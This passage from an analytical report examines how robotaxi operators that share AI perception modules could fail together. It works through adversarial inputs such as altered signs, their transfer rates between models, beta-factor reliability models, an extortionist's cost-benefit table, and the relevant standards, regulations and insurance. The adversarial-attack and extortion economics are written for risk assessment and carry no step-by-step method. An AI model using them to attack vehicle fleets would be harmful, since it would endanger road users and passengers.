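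Pulling over is harder than stopping in the lane because the car has to find a space, change lanes and avoid other traffic, possibly with unreliable sensors. If its perception model has been fooled, a slow stop in the lane could be safer than a lane change based on false data. But while one stopped car may cause a short delay, a hundred can block tow trucks and ambulances. An assessor should ask each operator how its cars choose between stopping and pulling over, whether they can still pull over without a connection, and who has to act before they can move again. In Wuhan, one passenger's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency service responded.

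### A sample inventory and its gaps

The entries below are for three hypothetical operators with 500 cars in one city.

| Layer | Operator A, 300 cars | Operator B, 120 cars | Operator C, 80 cars | What could fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | Supplier L | Supplier L | Supplier M | A and B: false or missing points |
| Chip | Supplier N | Supplier N | Supplier N | All: hardware fault or faulty driver |
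| Perception model | Own model | Supplier P's model, checksum confirmed | Same version from P, checksum confirmed | B and C: errors caused by the same adversarial input |
| Visual encoder | Public encoder, retrained | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly all; transfer test needed |
| Training data | Own recordings, simulator S | P's data, undisclosed | P's data, undisclosed | B and C; link to A unknown |
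| Map | Supplier Q, changes loaded daily | Supplier Q, changes loaded daily | Own map | A and B: the same wrong entry |
| Updates | Own channel | P sends directly | C tests P's updates first | B first, then C if its tests miss the fault |
| Cloud and mobile link | Cloud R, one network | Cloud R, same network | Own servers, two networks | A and B: lost connection |
| Remote assistance | Own staff | Contractor T | Contractor T | B and C: one overloaded queue |
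| When unsure | Stops in lane | Stops in lane | Pulls over if possible | A and B: blocked lanes |

For an adversarial sign, the perception row is a better starting point than the chip row because its 200 cars run identical weights, even though the chip row covers all 500 cars. The cloud row covers 420, but an attacker couldn't bring down the cloud link with a sign. Adding up the rows would count the same cars several times, so the assessor should estimate each cause separately.

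Supplier secrecy leaves gaps in nearly every inventory. The suppliers in the four-car test, for example, are still unnamed. An operator that buys a finished perception system for its vehicles may never learn which public encoder the supplier started from or which contractor labelled the training pictures.

Regulators can close some of these gaps. A judge reprimanded Waymo for withholding its blackout figures, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and the company disclosed the count of 1,593 stops in a later filing. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo still declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had per vehicle, according to the SFCTA. Those figures would help show how many more cars the staff could have handled.

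If an entry is still unknown, the assessor should not treat the firms as independent. In the sample inventory, an input that exploits the public encoder might affect only A's 300 cars, or all 500 if supplier P started from the same encoder and the input still works after the later training. The loss estimate should include both figures until P says whether it used that encoder or a transfer test rules one figure out.

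## Calculating the joint loss across firms

An inventory shows which firms could fail together, but not how likely that is or what it would cost. The example below is invented, including its probabilities and prices. Ten robotaxi operators run 1,000 vehicles each. There is a 2% chance each year that an attacker defeats any given perception module by finding and using an input that makes vehicles with that module fail on the road.

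### The same average, a very different worst year

Suppose first that every operator has its own module and that the attacks are independent. Then

chance of exactly k affected firms = C(10, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k firms out of ten. For six firms this is 210 × 0.02⁶ × 0.98⁴, or about 1.2 in 100 million. Adding the chances for seven to ten firms brings the total to about 1.3 in 100 million. Even then, the six failures could be months apart.

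Now suppose that six of the operators buy the same module and the other four keep their own.

| Per year | Ten separate modules | Six firms share one module |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected firms | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of at least one affected firm | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Chance of six or more affected firms | 1.3 in 100 million | 2% |
| Variance of the number of affected firms | 0.196 | 0.784 |

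Sharing nearly halves the chance of a failure in a given year, because there are only five modules to defeat instead of ten. But when the shared module fails, 6,000 vehicles fail together. A regulator who judged safety by the number of years without a failure would probably overlook this and conclude that sharing had made the city safer.

The variance measures how far the yearly number tends to be from its average. One firm with its own module contributes 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, so ten such firms contribute 0.196. Six firms that always fail together contribute 6² × 0.0196, and the other four add 4 × 0.0196, for a total of 0.784.

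This matters when the loss grows faster than the number of affected firms, as it would if tow trucks and remote staff ran out. Suppose the loss is proportional to the square of that number. The expected square is the variance plus the square of the average, so it rises from 0.236 to 0.824. The expected loss is therefore 3.5 times as large, although the expected number of affected firms is the same. Nobody has measured how the loss actually grows with the number of affected robotaxi firms.

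### When the input also works on the other four

The 2% so far assumes no link between the shared module and the other four. An input that defeats the shared module may also transfer. If each of the other four then fails with probability t, independently of the rest,

chance that at least one more fails = 1 − (1 − t)⁴

The tests on production cars give two possible values of t: 6.67%, the share of combinations that worked on the cars, and 51.6%, the average in the original papers.

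| Given that the shared module fails | No link (t = 2%) | t = 6.67% | t = 51.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the other four fails | 7.8% | 24% | 95% |
| All four fail | 0.00002% | 0.002% | 7.1% |
| Yearly chance that all ten firms fail | 3 in a billion | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 700 |

These rates are only illustrative because the tests measured how often patterns designed on one model fooled other models or a car's sign display. The joint loss in the example depends on the chance that an input that stops or crashes one supplier's vehicles does the same to another supplier's. An attacker who optimised the input on several models at once might also succeed more often than either rate suggests.

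The formula also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the shared module has failed, each of the other four fails or survives independently of the rest. This is unlikely if their suppliers all started from the same public model. In the extreme case, the four either all fail or all survive. With t at 6.67%, the chance that at least one more fails then drops from 24% to 6.67%, but the yearly chance that all ten fail rises from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 750. Assuming conditional independence can therefore overstate the chance that the failure spreads at all while badly understating the chance that all ten fail.

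### Vulnerable, exposed and idle vehicles

When the shared module fails, 6,000 vehicles are vulnerable, but most of them will never meet the input. If 1% do, 60 vehicles are exposed, and only some of those will come to harm. The operators, however, may not know which vehicles will meet the input next. If they withdraw the module until the supplier has repaired it, all 6,000 stand idle. The joint loss therefore has two parts:

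direct loss = 6,000 × share exposed × average loss per exposed vehicle

idling loss = 6,000 × income lost per vehicle per day × days withdrawn

At $200 a day, each day of withdrawal costs $1.2 million. The direct loss from 60 exposed vehicles would equal that only if it averaged $20,000 per vehicle. To equal the $8.4 million cost of a week of withdrawal, it would have to average $140,000.

If the input only makes cars stop for fifteen minutes, idling them afterwards is clearly a larger loss than the incident itself. If it makes them hit pedestrians, the direct loss could be larger, and it is hard to measure in money. The two losses also tend to rise together, because a regulator will probably want more evidence of a repair after a death than after a traffic jam.

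The Wuhan outage, which nobody has linked to an attack, allows a rough comparison between the loss during an outage and the loss during the shutdown that follows. A hundred cars stuck for two hours each lose about eight vehicle-days. If 500 cars then stood idle for the four months before Baidu's service partly reopened, they lost about 60,000 vehicle-days.

Transfer increases the idling loss. When t is 6.67%, about 270 additional vehicles stand idle on average, and the cost of a week's idling rises from $8.4 million to $8.8 million. When t is 51.6%, about 2,060 additional vehicles stand idle, and the cost is $11.3 million.

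Adding up the operators' lost income gives only a rough measure of the joint loss. When one operator stops, most of its passengers can switch to the other nine, so its rivals gain part of the income it loses. When six stop, the remaining 4,000 vehicles can't carry everyone, and the people left without a ride suffer a loss that doesn't appear in any operator's accounts.

### The beta-factor model

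Reliability engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis existed. A plant with two backup pumps is not much safer than one with a single pump if the same flood stops both. In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on such failures and date the first guideline on modelling them to 1975.

The simplest method splits each component's failure probability p into two parts:

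- β × p comes from a cause that all the components share.
- (1 − β) × p comes from causes that affect one component alone.

The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in PTC's software manual. For rare failures, β is close to the correlation coefficient between the failures of two components. In the example, the six firms that share one module form a group with β = 1, since any input that defeats the module defeats all six.

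An assessor could also treat all ten firms as one group and use β for whatever their separately built modules have in common. The yearly chance that all ten fail is then about β × 2%.

| β | Where the value comes from | Yearly chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Low end for diverse programmable electronics | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.05 | High end for diverse programmable electronics | 1 in 1,000 |
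| 0.46 | AI judges from seven model families | 1 in 110 |
| 1 | One identical module | 1 in 50 |

The first three values come from *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), which applies the beta factor to AI systems that check one another. The electronics range is the one engineers expect under IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The third value is based on an earlier finding that nine language models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent judges. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, which converts to a β of about 0.46 at an assumed error rate of 10%.

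The 0.46 figure cannot be used directly in a calculation about vehicles, because it comes from judges that were assessing answers and were not under attack. The conversion is also exact only if every judge makes the shared errors. Under other kinds of dependence, 0.46 is an upper bound. It is still a good reason not to assume that modules from different AI suppliers are as independent as differently designed electronics.

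The beta-factor model is too simple for some purposes because it assumes that a common cause makes either every firm fail or none, so it can't describe a cause that makes six firms in a group of ten fail. Rausand and Lundteigen list several extensions, including the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock occurs and each component then fails independently with a fixed probability. The transfer calculation for the other four operators has the same form.

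### Why the 2% does not stay fixed

All these models assume that the probability of the common cause is fixed, however many firms are exposed to it. This is reasonable for a flood, which does not become more likely because more pumps stand in its path. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) similarly notes that the usual correlated perils in insurance, such as hurricanes, have an outside trigger. But an attacker chooses a target, and a module that six firms use is a better target than one that a single firm uses.

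Suppose the 2% is the product of a 10% chance that somebody makes a serious attempt in a given year and a 20% chance that it succeeds. Suppose also that an extortionist expects to extract $500 per vulnerable vehicle and that an attempt costs $300,000.

| | Module in 1,000 vehicles | Module in 6,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if the attempt succeeds | $500,000 | $3 million |
| Expected reward, at 20% success | $100,000 | $600,000 |
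| Cost of the attempt | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Worth trying | No | Yes |

Extortionists who would have ignored a single operator now have a reason to try. If that raises the chance of a serious attempt from 10% to 30%, the yearly chance of defeat becomes 6%.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, derive the general version of this for AI agents that financial firms build on a common model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They find that an accident, such as a bad update, behaves like the common shock in the reliability models, whereas an intentional attacker chooses the parameters that those models treat as fixed. The risk that diversification cannot remove then grows with the number of systems if the attacker's prize grows in proportion to that number and the cost of the attack stays the same. The extortion example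 assumes both conditions.

Here is the result again, with the shared module at 6% and the other four still at 2%.

| Per year | Six share, fixed 2% | Six share, attackers respond (6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected firms | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Chance of six or more affected firms | 2% | 6% |
| Variance | 0.784 | 2.11 |
| Chance that all ten fail, with t = 51.6% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 235 |
| Expected idling loss for the six, at one week | $168,000 | $504,000 |

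Once attackers respond, sharing raises the expected number of affected firms above 0.2. It then worsens the average year as well as the worst one, so even an assessor who cares only about averages has a reason to consider it. But if attackers tripled the risk to all ten separate modules, the chance of six or more failing in a year would still be only about 8 in a million.

It is unknown how strongly attackers would respond, and the 6% is only a guess at a plausible size. A fraudster who needs one car to brake at the right moment gains little from the other 5,999. A supplier with six customers can also afford more testing than a supplier with one, which could lower the probability. But if all six customers hold a copy of the model, attackers have more places to steal it from. If each customer has a 1% yearly chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 6%.

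### Which inputs drive the answer

The table changes one input at a time, starting from the version with a fixed 2%.

| Input | Change | Effect | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of defeating the shared module | 2% to 6% | Chance of six or more rises from 2% to 6% | None; no confirmed attack of this kind on a fleet |
| Firms sharing the module | Six to five | Chance of six or more falls from 2% to 0.19% | Supplier contracts, mostly secret |
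| Transfer to each of the other four | 6.67% to 51.6% | Chance of all ten rises from 1 in 2.5 million to 1 in 700 | A few tests, mostly of models rather than vehicles |
| Share of vehicles exposed | 1% to 5% | Exposed vehicles rise from 60 to 300; idling loss unchanged | Traffic counts, but no record from a real attack |
| Average loss per exposed vehicle | $1,000 to $100,000 | Direct loss rises from $60,000 to $6 million | Ordinary collision claims, as a rough guide |
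| Days withdrawn | 1 to 30 | Idling loss rises from $1.2 million to $36 million | A few outages with other causes |

Moving from six firms to five reduces the risk less than it appears to. The chance of losing five or more firms is still 2%, and losing five would be nearly as bad as losing six. The drop to 0.19% results from the assessor's choice of threshold, so a report should give the chance of each possible number of affected firms.

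The expected loss depends most on the yearly chance of defeat and the length of the withdrawal. With a 2% chance and a one-day withdrawal, the expected idling loss is $24,000 a year. With a 6% chance and a 30-day withdrawal, it is $2.16 million, 90 times as much. If an insurer quotes a single figure from such a calculation, that figure mostly reflects the assumptions behind it.

Even a clean record would not narrow the range much. If ten modules had each been on the road for five years and nobody had defeated any of them, those 50 module-years would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8% a year, which barely rules out the 6%. That record would also be a poor guide to next year if the fleets grow and attract more ambitious attackers. It seems more useful to calculate the joint loss if the module failed tomorrow, which needs no estimate of the 2%, and then ask whether the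 firms and the city could cope with it.

### Published models of shared vendors

Most published models of firms sharing an AI supplier concern banks and financial markets. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, with about 2,500 service links between them. The simulation runs in steps:

1. An attacker compromises one vendor.
2. Other vendors that serve the same banks catch the problem with a fixed probability.
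3. Banks that use a compromised vendor become impaired. The risk is higher for banks that depend more on AI and on that vendor.
4. Impaired banks pass losses to the banks that have lent to them.
5. Each vendor recovers with a fixed probability per step, as its patches take effect.

Simulated attacks that began at one of the most critical vendors caused an average loss about 8.3 times as large as those that began at vendors of middling importance, although the critical vendors scored only about 3.1 times as high on criticality. Leytes attributes this gap to the additional banks that a critical vendor serves. The explanation is reasonable for the simulation, but the simulation uses synthetic data and rules that Leytes assumed. Leytes states that no figure in the paper is a forecast for a real institution.

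The simulated attacks also differ from an adversarial input. They include cutting off the vendor's service, planting a backdoor and stealing data, all of which reach the banks through the vendor. A bank does not have to encounter a particular input to be affected, so the simulation has no counterpart to the gap between 6,000 vulnerable vehicles and 60 exposed ones.

Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, comes closer to a measurement in theory, with an equation in which the correlation between two banks' AI decisions depends on how much their vendors overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Instead of measuring that overlap, however, the study links banks of similar size. It finds that a bank's profits tend to be higher when banks of similar size mention generative AI in their official filings. Kikuchi reads this as a sign that large banks have become "algorithmically coupled". But banks of similar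 size have much else in common, and profits that rise together are weak evidence that the banks' AI systems would fail at the same time. The study's separate causal estimate concerns the cost of adopting AI and is based on 10 banks that adopted it and 36 that did not.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors whose AI systems share part of their error. The shared error moves prices, and the systems learn from those prices, which makes their next errors larger. If each round adds a fraction r of the loss added in the round before, the total loss is 1 / (1 − r) times the original. Meng and Chen estimate r at 0.15 to 0.35, so the worst losses would be 18% to 54% larger than without the feedback.

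Their data cover 99.5 million holdings of 10,957 investment managers. On a scale where 1 means identical portfolios, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards. Meng and Chen acknowledge that this tests for slow convergence, not the sudden herding that would cause a crash. Other trends, such as the growing weight of a few large technology companies, could also have made portfolios more alike. Road traffic has loosely similar feedback, since one stalled robotaxi can block the next, but nobody has estimated r for traffic.

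Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention, not monitoring, can lower the shared risk of irreversible harm. But they assume in their proof that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which is already much of the conclusion. That assumption is fair for a car that hits someone within a second of seeing a false sign, but not for cars that have yet to reach the sign, because somebody can still take it down. All the numbers in the paper are illustrative.

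### Published models of many agents

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the beta factor to three language-model agents that do one job together by voting. A shared failure makes all three fail at once, and otherwise they fail independently. If each agent fails 2% of the time and nothing is shared, at least two fail together in about 0.12% of cases. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, this rises to about 0.30%. Adding more agents can't bring it below 0.2%, the rate of the shared failure. The paper also treats the rule that combines the votes as a component that can fail, and adding agents doesn't protect against that.

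*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses nearly the same structure. With some probability, all the agents are right or all are wrong, and otherwise they err independently. The paper presents this as a way to isolate shared errors, not as a full account of how agents depend on one another. An assessor can use either model to calculate the effect of a given amount of shared error, but still has to find out how much there is.

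*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tests this in simulated markets where language-model agents trade. Having the same provider did not predict which agents would make uncorrected errors together, which is a problem for anyone relying on an inventory of providers. Two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. When the agents received misleading information, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the correct value as they did with random noise alone.

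If driving models followed the same pattern, ten operators with ten suppliers could be less independent than the example assumes, and could become even less so as the models improved. But the paper leaves open whether the pattern extends beyond markets. Trading agents read the same news and try to reach the same correct price, whereas vehicles at different junctions see different scenes. Those scenes would become more alike if strangers copied an adversarial sign and put it up at other junctions.

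Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) give no probabilities in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, but they suggest a way to measure the overlap. They call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. In their hypothetical example, a bank's five fraud-detection agents, all built on one base model, approve a new kind of fraud with high confidence. They propose giving every agent the same familiar and new cases and comparing how often the agents disagree on each kind. Agents that differ on familiar fraud but all miss the new kind probably share a blind spot.

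Reid and colleagues wrote for a single organisation that controls all its agents. For ten rival operators, a regulator or test laboratory would need to extend the transfer matrix to all ten systems and record a result for each object. The share of objects that defeat six or more systems would then replace the borrowed transfer rates and the assumption of conditional independence, but not the 2%.

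## Why one firm's risk management misses the joint loss

None of the ten operators in the worked example has much reason to calculate the joint loss, however good its risk team is. Each team estimates what a defeated module would cost its own company. It leaves out the delay to an ambulance stuck behind the stalled cars, because the company probably won't pay for it. Economists call a cost like this, which falls on people outside the decision, an externality. The team also can't find out whether a rival bought the same module, because most supply contracts are secret.

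A firm may even prefer to fail at the same time as its rivals. If it fails alone, it may permanently lose passengers to them. If every operator's cars stop on the same day, its managers can point out that they bought the same product as everyone else. Regulators can weaken this incentive by holding back the whole industry after one firm's failure, as the licence freeze after the Wuhan stoppage did.

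### Two firms and the best module

Suppose operators A and B each choose between perception modules X and Y. X is more accurate, so ordinary crashes cost a firm $10 million a year with X and $11 million with Y. Attackers have a 2% chance each year of defeating each module, independently of the other. A defeat costs each firm that uses the module $50 million, or $1 million a year on average. If both fleets fail together, passengers, other road users and the city lose a further $200 million, which neither firm pays.

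| Choice | Firms' own yearly costs | Expected loss to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use X | $22 million | $4 million | $26 million |
| One uses X, the other Y | $23 million | $0.08 million | $23.08 million |
| Both use Y | $24 million | $4 million | $28 million |

X saves each firm $1 million a year whatever the other does, so both sensibly choose it. But the total cost would have been $2.92 million lower if one of them had chosen Y.

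Making the firms pay for the harm would not be enough. Suppose a new law charged each firm half of the $200 million. If A knows that B uses X, switching to Y costs A $1 million and cuts its expected liability by 1.96% of $100 million, or $1.96 million, so A switches. But if A thinks B is equally likely to use either module, switching doesn't change the chance of a joint failure, and A stays with X. A would switch only if it were at least 76% sure that B uses X. Even with full disclosure, each firm would rather the other paid the extra $1 million.

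The result also depends on Y being nearly as good as X. If Y caused $5 million more in ordinary crash losses each year than X, the total would be lowest with both firms using X, despite the larger joint loss.

### What the engineering standards analyse

Vehicle engineers follow several documents relevant to adversarial inputs, but none of the four below requires a firm to ask who else uses a component.

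| Document | Unit of analysis | Treatment of suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), cybersecurity engineering | An "item": the components that carry out a function of the vehicle | Customer and supplier agree who does which security task |
| ISO 21448 (2022), hazards without faults | One intended function and the scenarios it may meet | Supplier provides evidence for that function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), AI safety in vehicles | An AI system and the vehicle function it serves | Supplier provides evidence about the model and its data |
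| UN Regulation 155, cybersecurity approval | A manufacturer's management system and one vehicle type | Manufacturer shows how it manages supplier risks |

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers identify what needs protection and how an attacker could cause harm. They rate the harm to road users and the feasibility of the attack, then combine the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5. One feasibility rating considers the time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that the attacker needs. It works quite well for an adversarial sign, because a design posted online reduces several of these needs. But the basic method gives the same risk value whether one firm uses the module or six do.

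The severity scale from EVITA, a European research project that ended in 2011, rated injuries in several vehicles as more severe than the same injuries in one. An assessor could add a similar category for harm across firms, though someone would still have to find out which firms to count.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such errors and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios they don't know about. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers accidental dirt on a sign but leaves an attacker's imitation of that dirt to the security analysis. If a firm has separate safety and security teams, each may assume that the other is testing altered signs.

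ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety work to the errors of trained models. A firm that follows it would examine the training data, build an argument that the model is safe enough and monitor the model after release. The firm might well record that its model started from a public encoder, because the encoder affects the quality of the firm's own product, but it would have no reason to record that a competitor's model started from the same one.

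Unlike the other three, UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it, and it has covered all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. Its list of threats includes false satellite positioning messages. At least once a year, manufacturers must tell the approval authority what their monitoring has found, including new attacks. An authority that receives reports from several manufacturers could compare them, but the regulation doesn't require it to look for a shared cause.

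The supplier is usually the only party that knows how many firms depend on its module. ISO/SAE 21434 allows it to develop a component before it has a customer, based on stated assumptions about the vehicle. Six customers may then base their analyses on the same supplier document. If the supplier overlooked printed patterns, all six could overlook them too, and risk assessments that looked separate to a regulator would contain the same mistake.

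### Rules for automated vehicles in 2026

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses, including adversarial examples. The requirement does not apply directly to cars, because Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including vehicle type-approval, from most of the Act's duties. The European Commission must, however, take Article 15 and related requirements "into account" when it writes vehicle rules.

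The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026, governs how authorities approve a driving system for use in a type of fully automated vehicle. An assessor should look for evidence on adversarial inputs in the type-approval file, because a declaration of compliance with Article 15 does not authorize a robotaxi to operate on the road.

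The AI Act recognises risks that spread across companies, but only for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A specialised perception module would probably fall outside these rules, even if every robotaxi in Europe used it.

The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require each manufacturer to show that its own system poses no unreasonable risk, mainly through a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. That evidence comes from simulation and from tests on tracks and real roads, followed by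 monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records a working group co-chair's explanation that the rules rely more on safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes it easier to ask for new evidence as attacks change. But two authorities could accept quite different evidence about adversarial inputs, and neither would necessarily test several manufacturers' vehicles with the same objects. The rules stay consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company.

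The UN rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries are asked to write into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, which will let participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it will probably take effect at the end of January 2027.

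Parts suppliers broadly welcomed the rules, but *Shaping the standard* (2026), from the European suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that excessive data retention would raise storage costs. Although that cost is real, investigators need the recordings to recognise that the same object stopped two manufacturers' cars.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards and need no federal approval of a driving system before selling it. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA, the national road-safety regulator, asked for public comments on the UN text, including on possible conflicts with those standards and effects on innovation. A country that has signed the 1998 agreement may incorporate all or part of such a regulation, or give notice that it can't.

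US incident reporting comes closer to a view across firms because many companies report to one agency. In 2026 NHTSA sought a three-year renewal of its reporting rules for automated driving and driver assistance, with lighter requirements focused on safety-critical information. But the rules concern crashes, so if 500 robotaxis from three firms stopped for an hour without a collision, most of the event would be missing from the data.

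China has gone further by writing a mandatory standard specifically for automated driving. GB 44721-2026 takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to passenger and freight vehicles with level 3 or level 4 automation. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must manage safety throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on test sites and on roads. The driving system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler developed it with language models and does not claim it is authoritative. Inspectors review the manufacturer's safety file and run tests to confirm it.

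The standard again applies to one manufacturer's system at a time, but a rule for each vehicle can still reduce joint failures. According to 凤凰网科技, a June 2026 draft requires a vehicle to control itself sensibly when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. If two firms' cars can both pull over safely without a connection, an outage of the mobile network they share does much less harm.

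A draft revision of China's road traffic law would strengthen national authorities' position. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 101 would have the police ministry and other departments assess the risks of automated-driving functions, and authorities could order manufacturers to suspend a risky system or recall vehicles. Officials who assess every manufacturer's functions could easily ask which models the manufacturers share, although no such duty appears in the summary.

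The second phase of the UN work may be the next chance to add such a duty internationally. In November 2026, China, the European Union, the United States and four other parties proposed preparing amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### When one cause reaches many insurance policies

An insurer that covers several operators has a direct interest in the joint loss, because it may have to pay all of them. It normally relies on diversification, meaning that many unrelated policies produce a fairly predictable total. Suppose that each of n policies has a chance p of a claim this year, and that the claims have correlation r. Then

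variance of the number of claims = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With p at 1%, even a small correlation makes a large difference.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 223 |

If the claims are independent, increasing the number of policies from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation from 100% of the expected claims to 10%. If the correlation between claims is 0.05, it falls only from about 243% to 223%. Selling more policies then mostly increases the loss in the worst year. Insurers call this accumulation risk and respond by capping what they pay, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or excluding the cause from coverage.

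AI exclusions became much easier to add in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, a US body that drafts standard policy forms, introduced them for general liability policies. The main form removes cover for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Fenwick, a law firm, describes the change as a move away from "silent" cover, where a policy neither includes nor excludes AI.

These forms are optional for insurers. Insurance News called the 2026 renewals the first real sign of how widely insurers would use them, and reported that exclusions had begun to appear in policies. By July, insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Neither article gives a market share, so it is unclear how many suppliers of driving software have lost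 cover.

It is also unclear whether the exclusions apply when an adversarial input fools a perception model. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the US insurance agents' association Big I, quotes the definition of generative AI as a trained system able to "create content or responses", such as text or images. A vision-language-action (VLA) driving model that writes out its reasoning seems to fit this definition, but a detector that outputs the label "stop sign" fits only if a label counts as a response. Insurers could therefore make different coverage decisions about similar crashes caused by the same altered sign.

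The effect on robotaxi operators may be mostly indirect. General liability policies usually exclude accidents involving vehicles the policyholder owns, which motor insurance covers instead. But one of the new forms applies to product liability, the cover a module's supplier needs when its customers' cars crash.

Lawyers who advise policyholders think insurance offers more protection. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the exclusion is optional and that other policies may cover AI losses, including lost business after a logistics platform fails. Coverage is plausible for a cloud outage but harder to establish for an adversarial sign. Cyber policies often require a security breach or a failure of the insured's computer systems, and property policies usually require physical damage. A fleet kept idle until a regulator sees proof of a repair may meet neither requirement.

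A reinsurer can see across several insurers' clients, but only if it collects the right information:

- An inventory of shared components for every insured fleet, with the number of vehicles running each model version at the busiest time, by city.
- Every policy that one input could trigger. The same reinsurer may stand behind an operator's motor cover and its supplier's product liability cover.
- Whether policies pay for idle vehicles after a firm or regulator withdraws a module.
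- A transfer matrix for the suppliers' systems.
- What counts as one event.

The contract's definition of an event can decide who pays. Suppose strangers put up 40 copies of an adversarial sign, each causing $2 million in claims, and the reinsurer pays whatever exceeds $20 million per event. If the contract treats the 40 signs as one event, the reinsurer pays $60 million of the $80 million total. If it treats them as 40 events, none reaches $20 million and the insurer pays the full $80 million.

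### How financial supervisors look across firms

Financial supervisors distinguish the safety of each bank from the safety of the system. The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk cover how each bank should manage its own models. The Bank also studies AI "at the level of the financial system", according to its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. No vehicle regulator described above has a comparable duty to study how several manufacturers' systems could fail together.

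Financial firms that use similar models face a risk like that of autonomous systems that share a perception module. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, if many banks rely on models with the same weakness, they may misjudge the same loans at once, and trading firms may take increasingly similar positions. Participants in a workshop recorded in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) thought that similar models could produce correlated errors even when they come from different vendors. The Bank for International Settlements' summary *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* includes similar training data in the same warning.

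The Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates national authorities, examines a supplier's criticality, concentration and substitutability. A regulator could apply all of these to a perception module:

- Criticality. Can the vehicle drive at all without it?
- Concentration. How many vehicles, from how many firms, use the same trained version?
- Substitutability. How long would a firm need to put another module into service?

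Replacing a module may take months, because an operator would have to test its whole vehicle again. A module with a modest market share could therefore matter more than a popular map service that firms can replace overnight.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires every bank, insurer or other covered firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. European supervisors combine the registers and designate critical suppliers, considering how many financial firms depend on each supplier, how important those firms are and how easily they could switch. The supervisors can then inspect these suppliers, demand information from them and issue recommendations. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including large cloud companies.

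Such a register would address the lack of information that kept operator A from switching to Y, even if only a regulator could read it. But a firm that downloads a free encoder may have no service contract to register, so a vehicle register would need to record where each model came from as well as who sold it.

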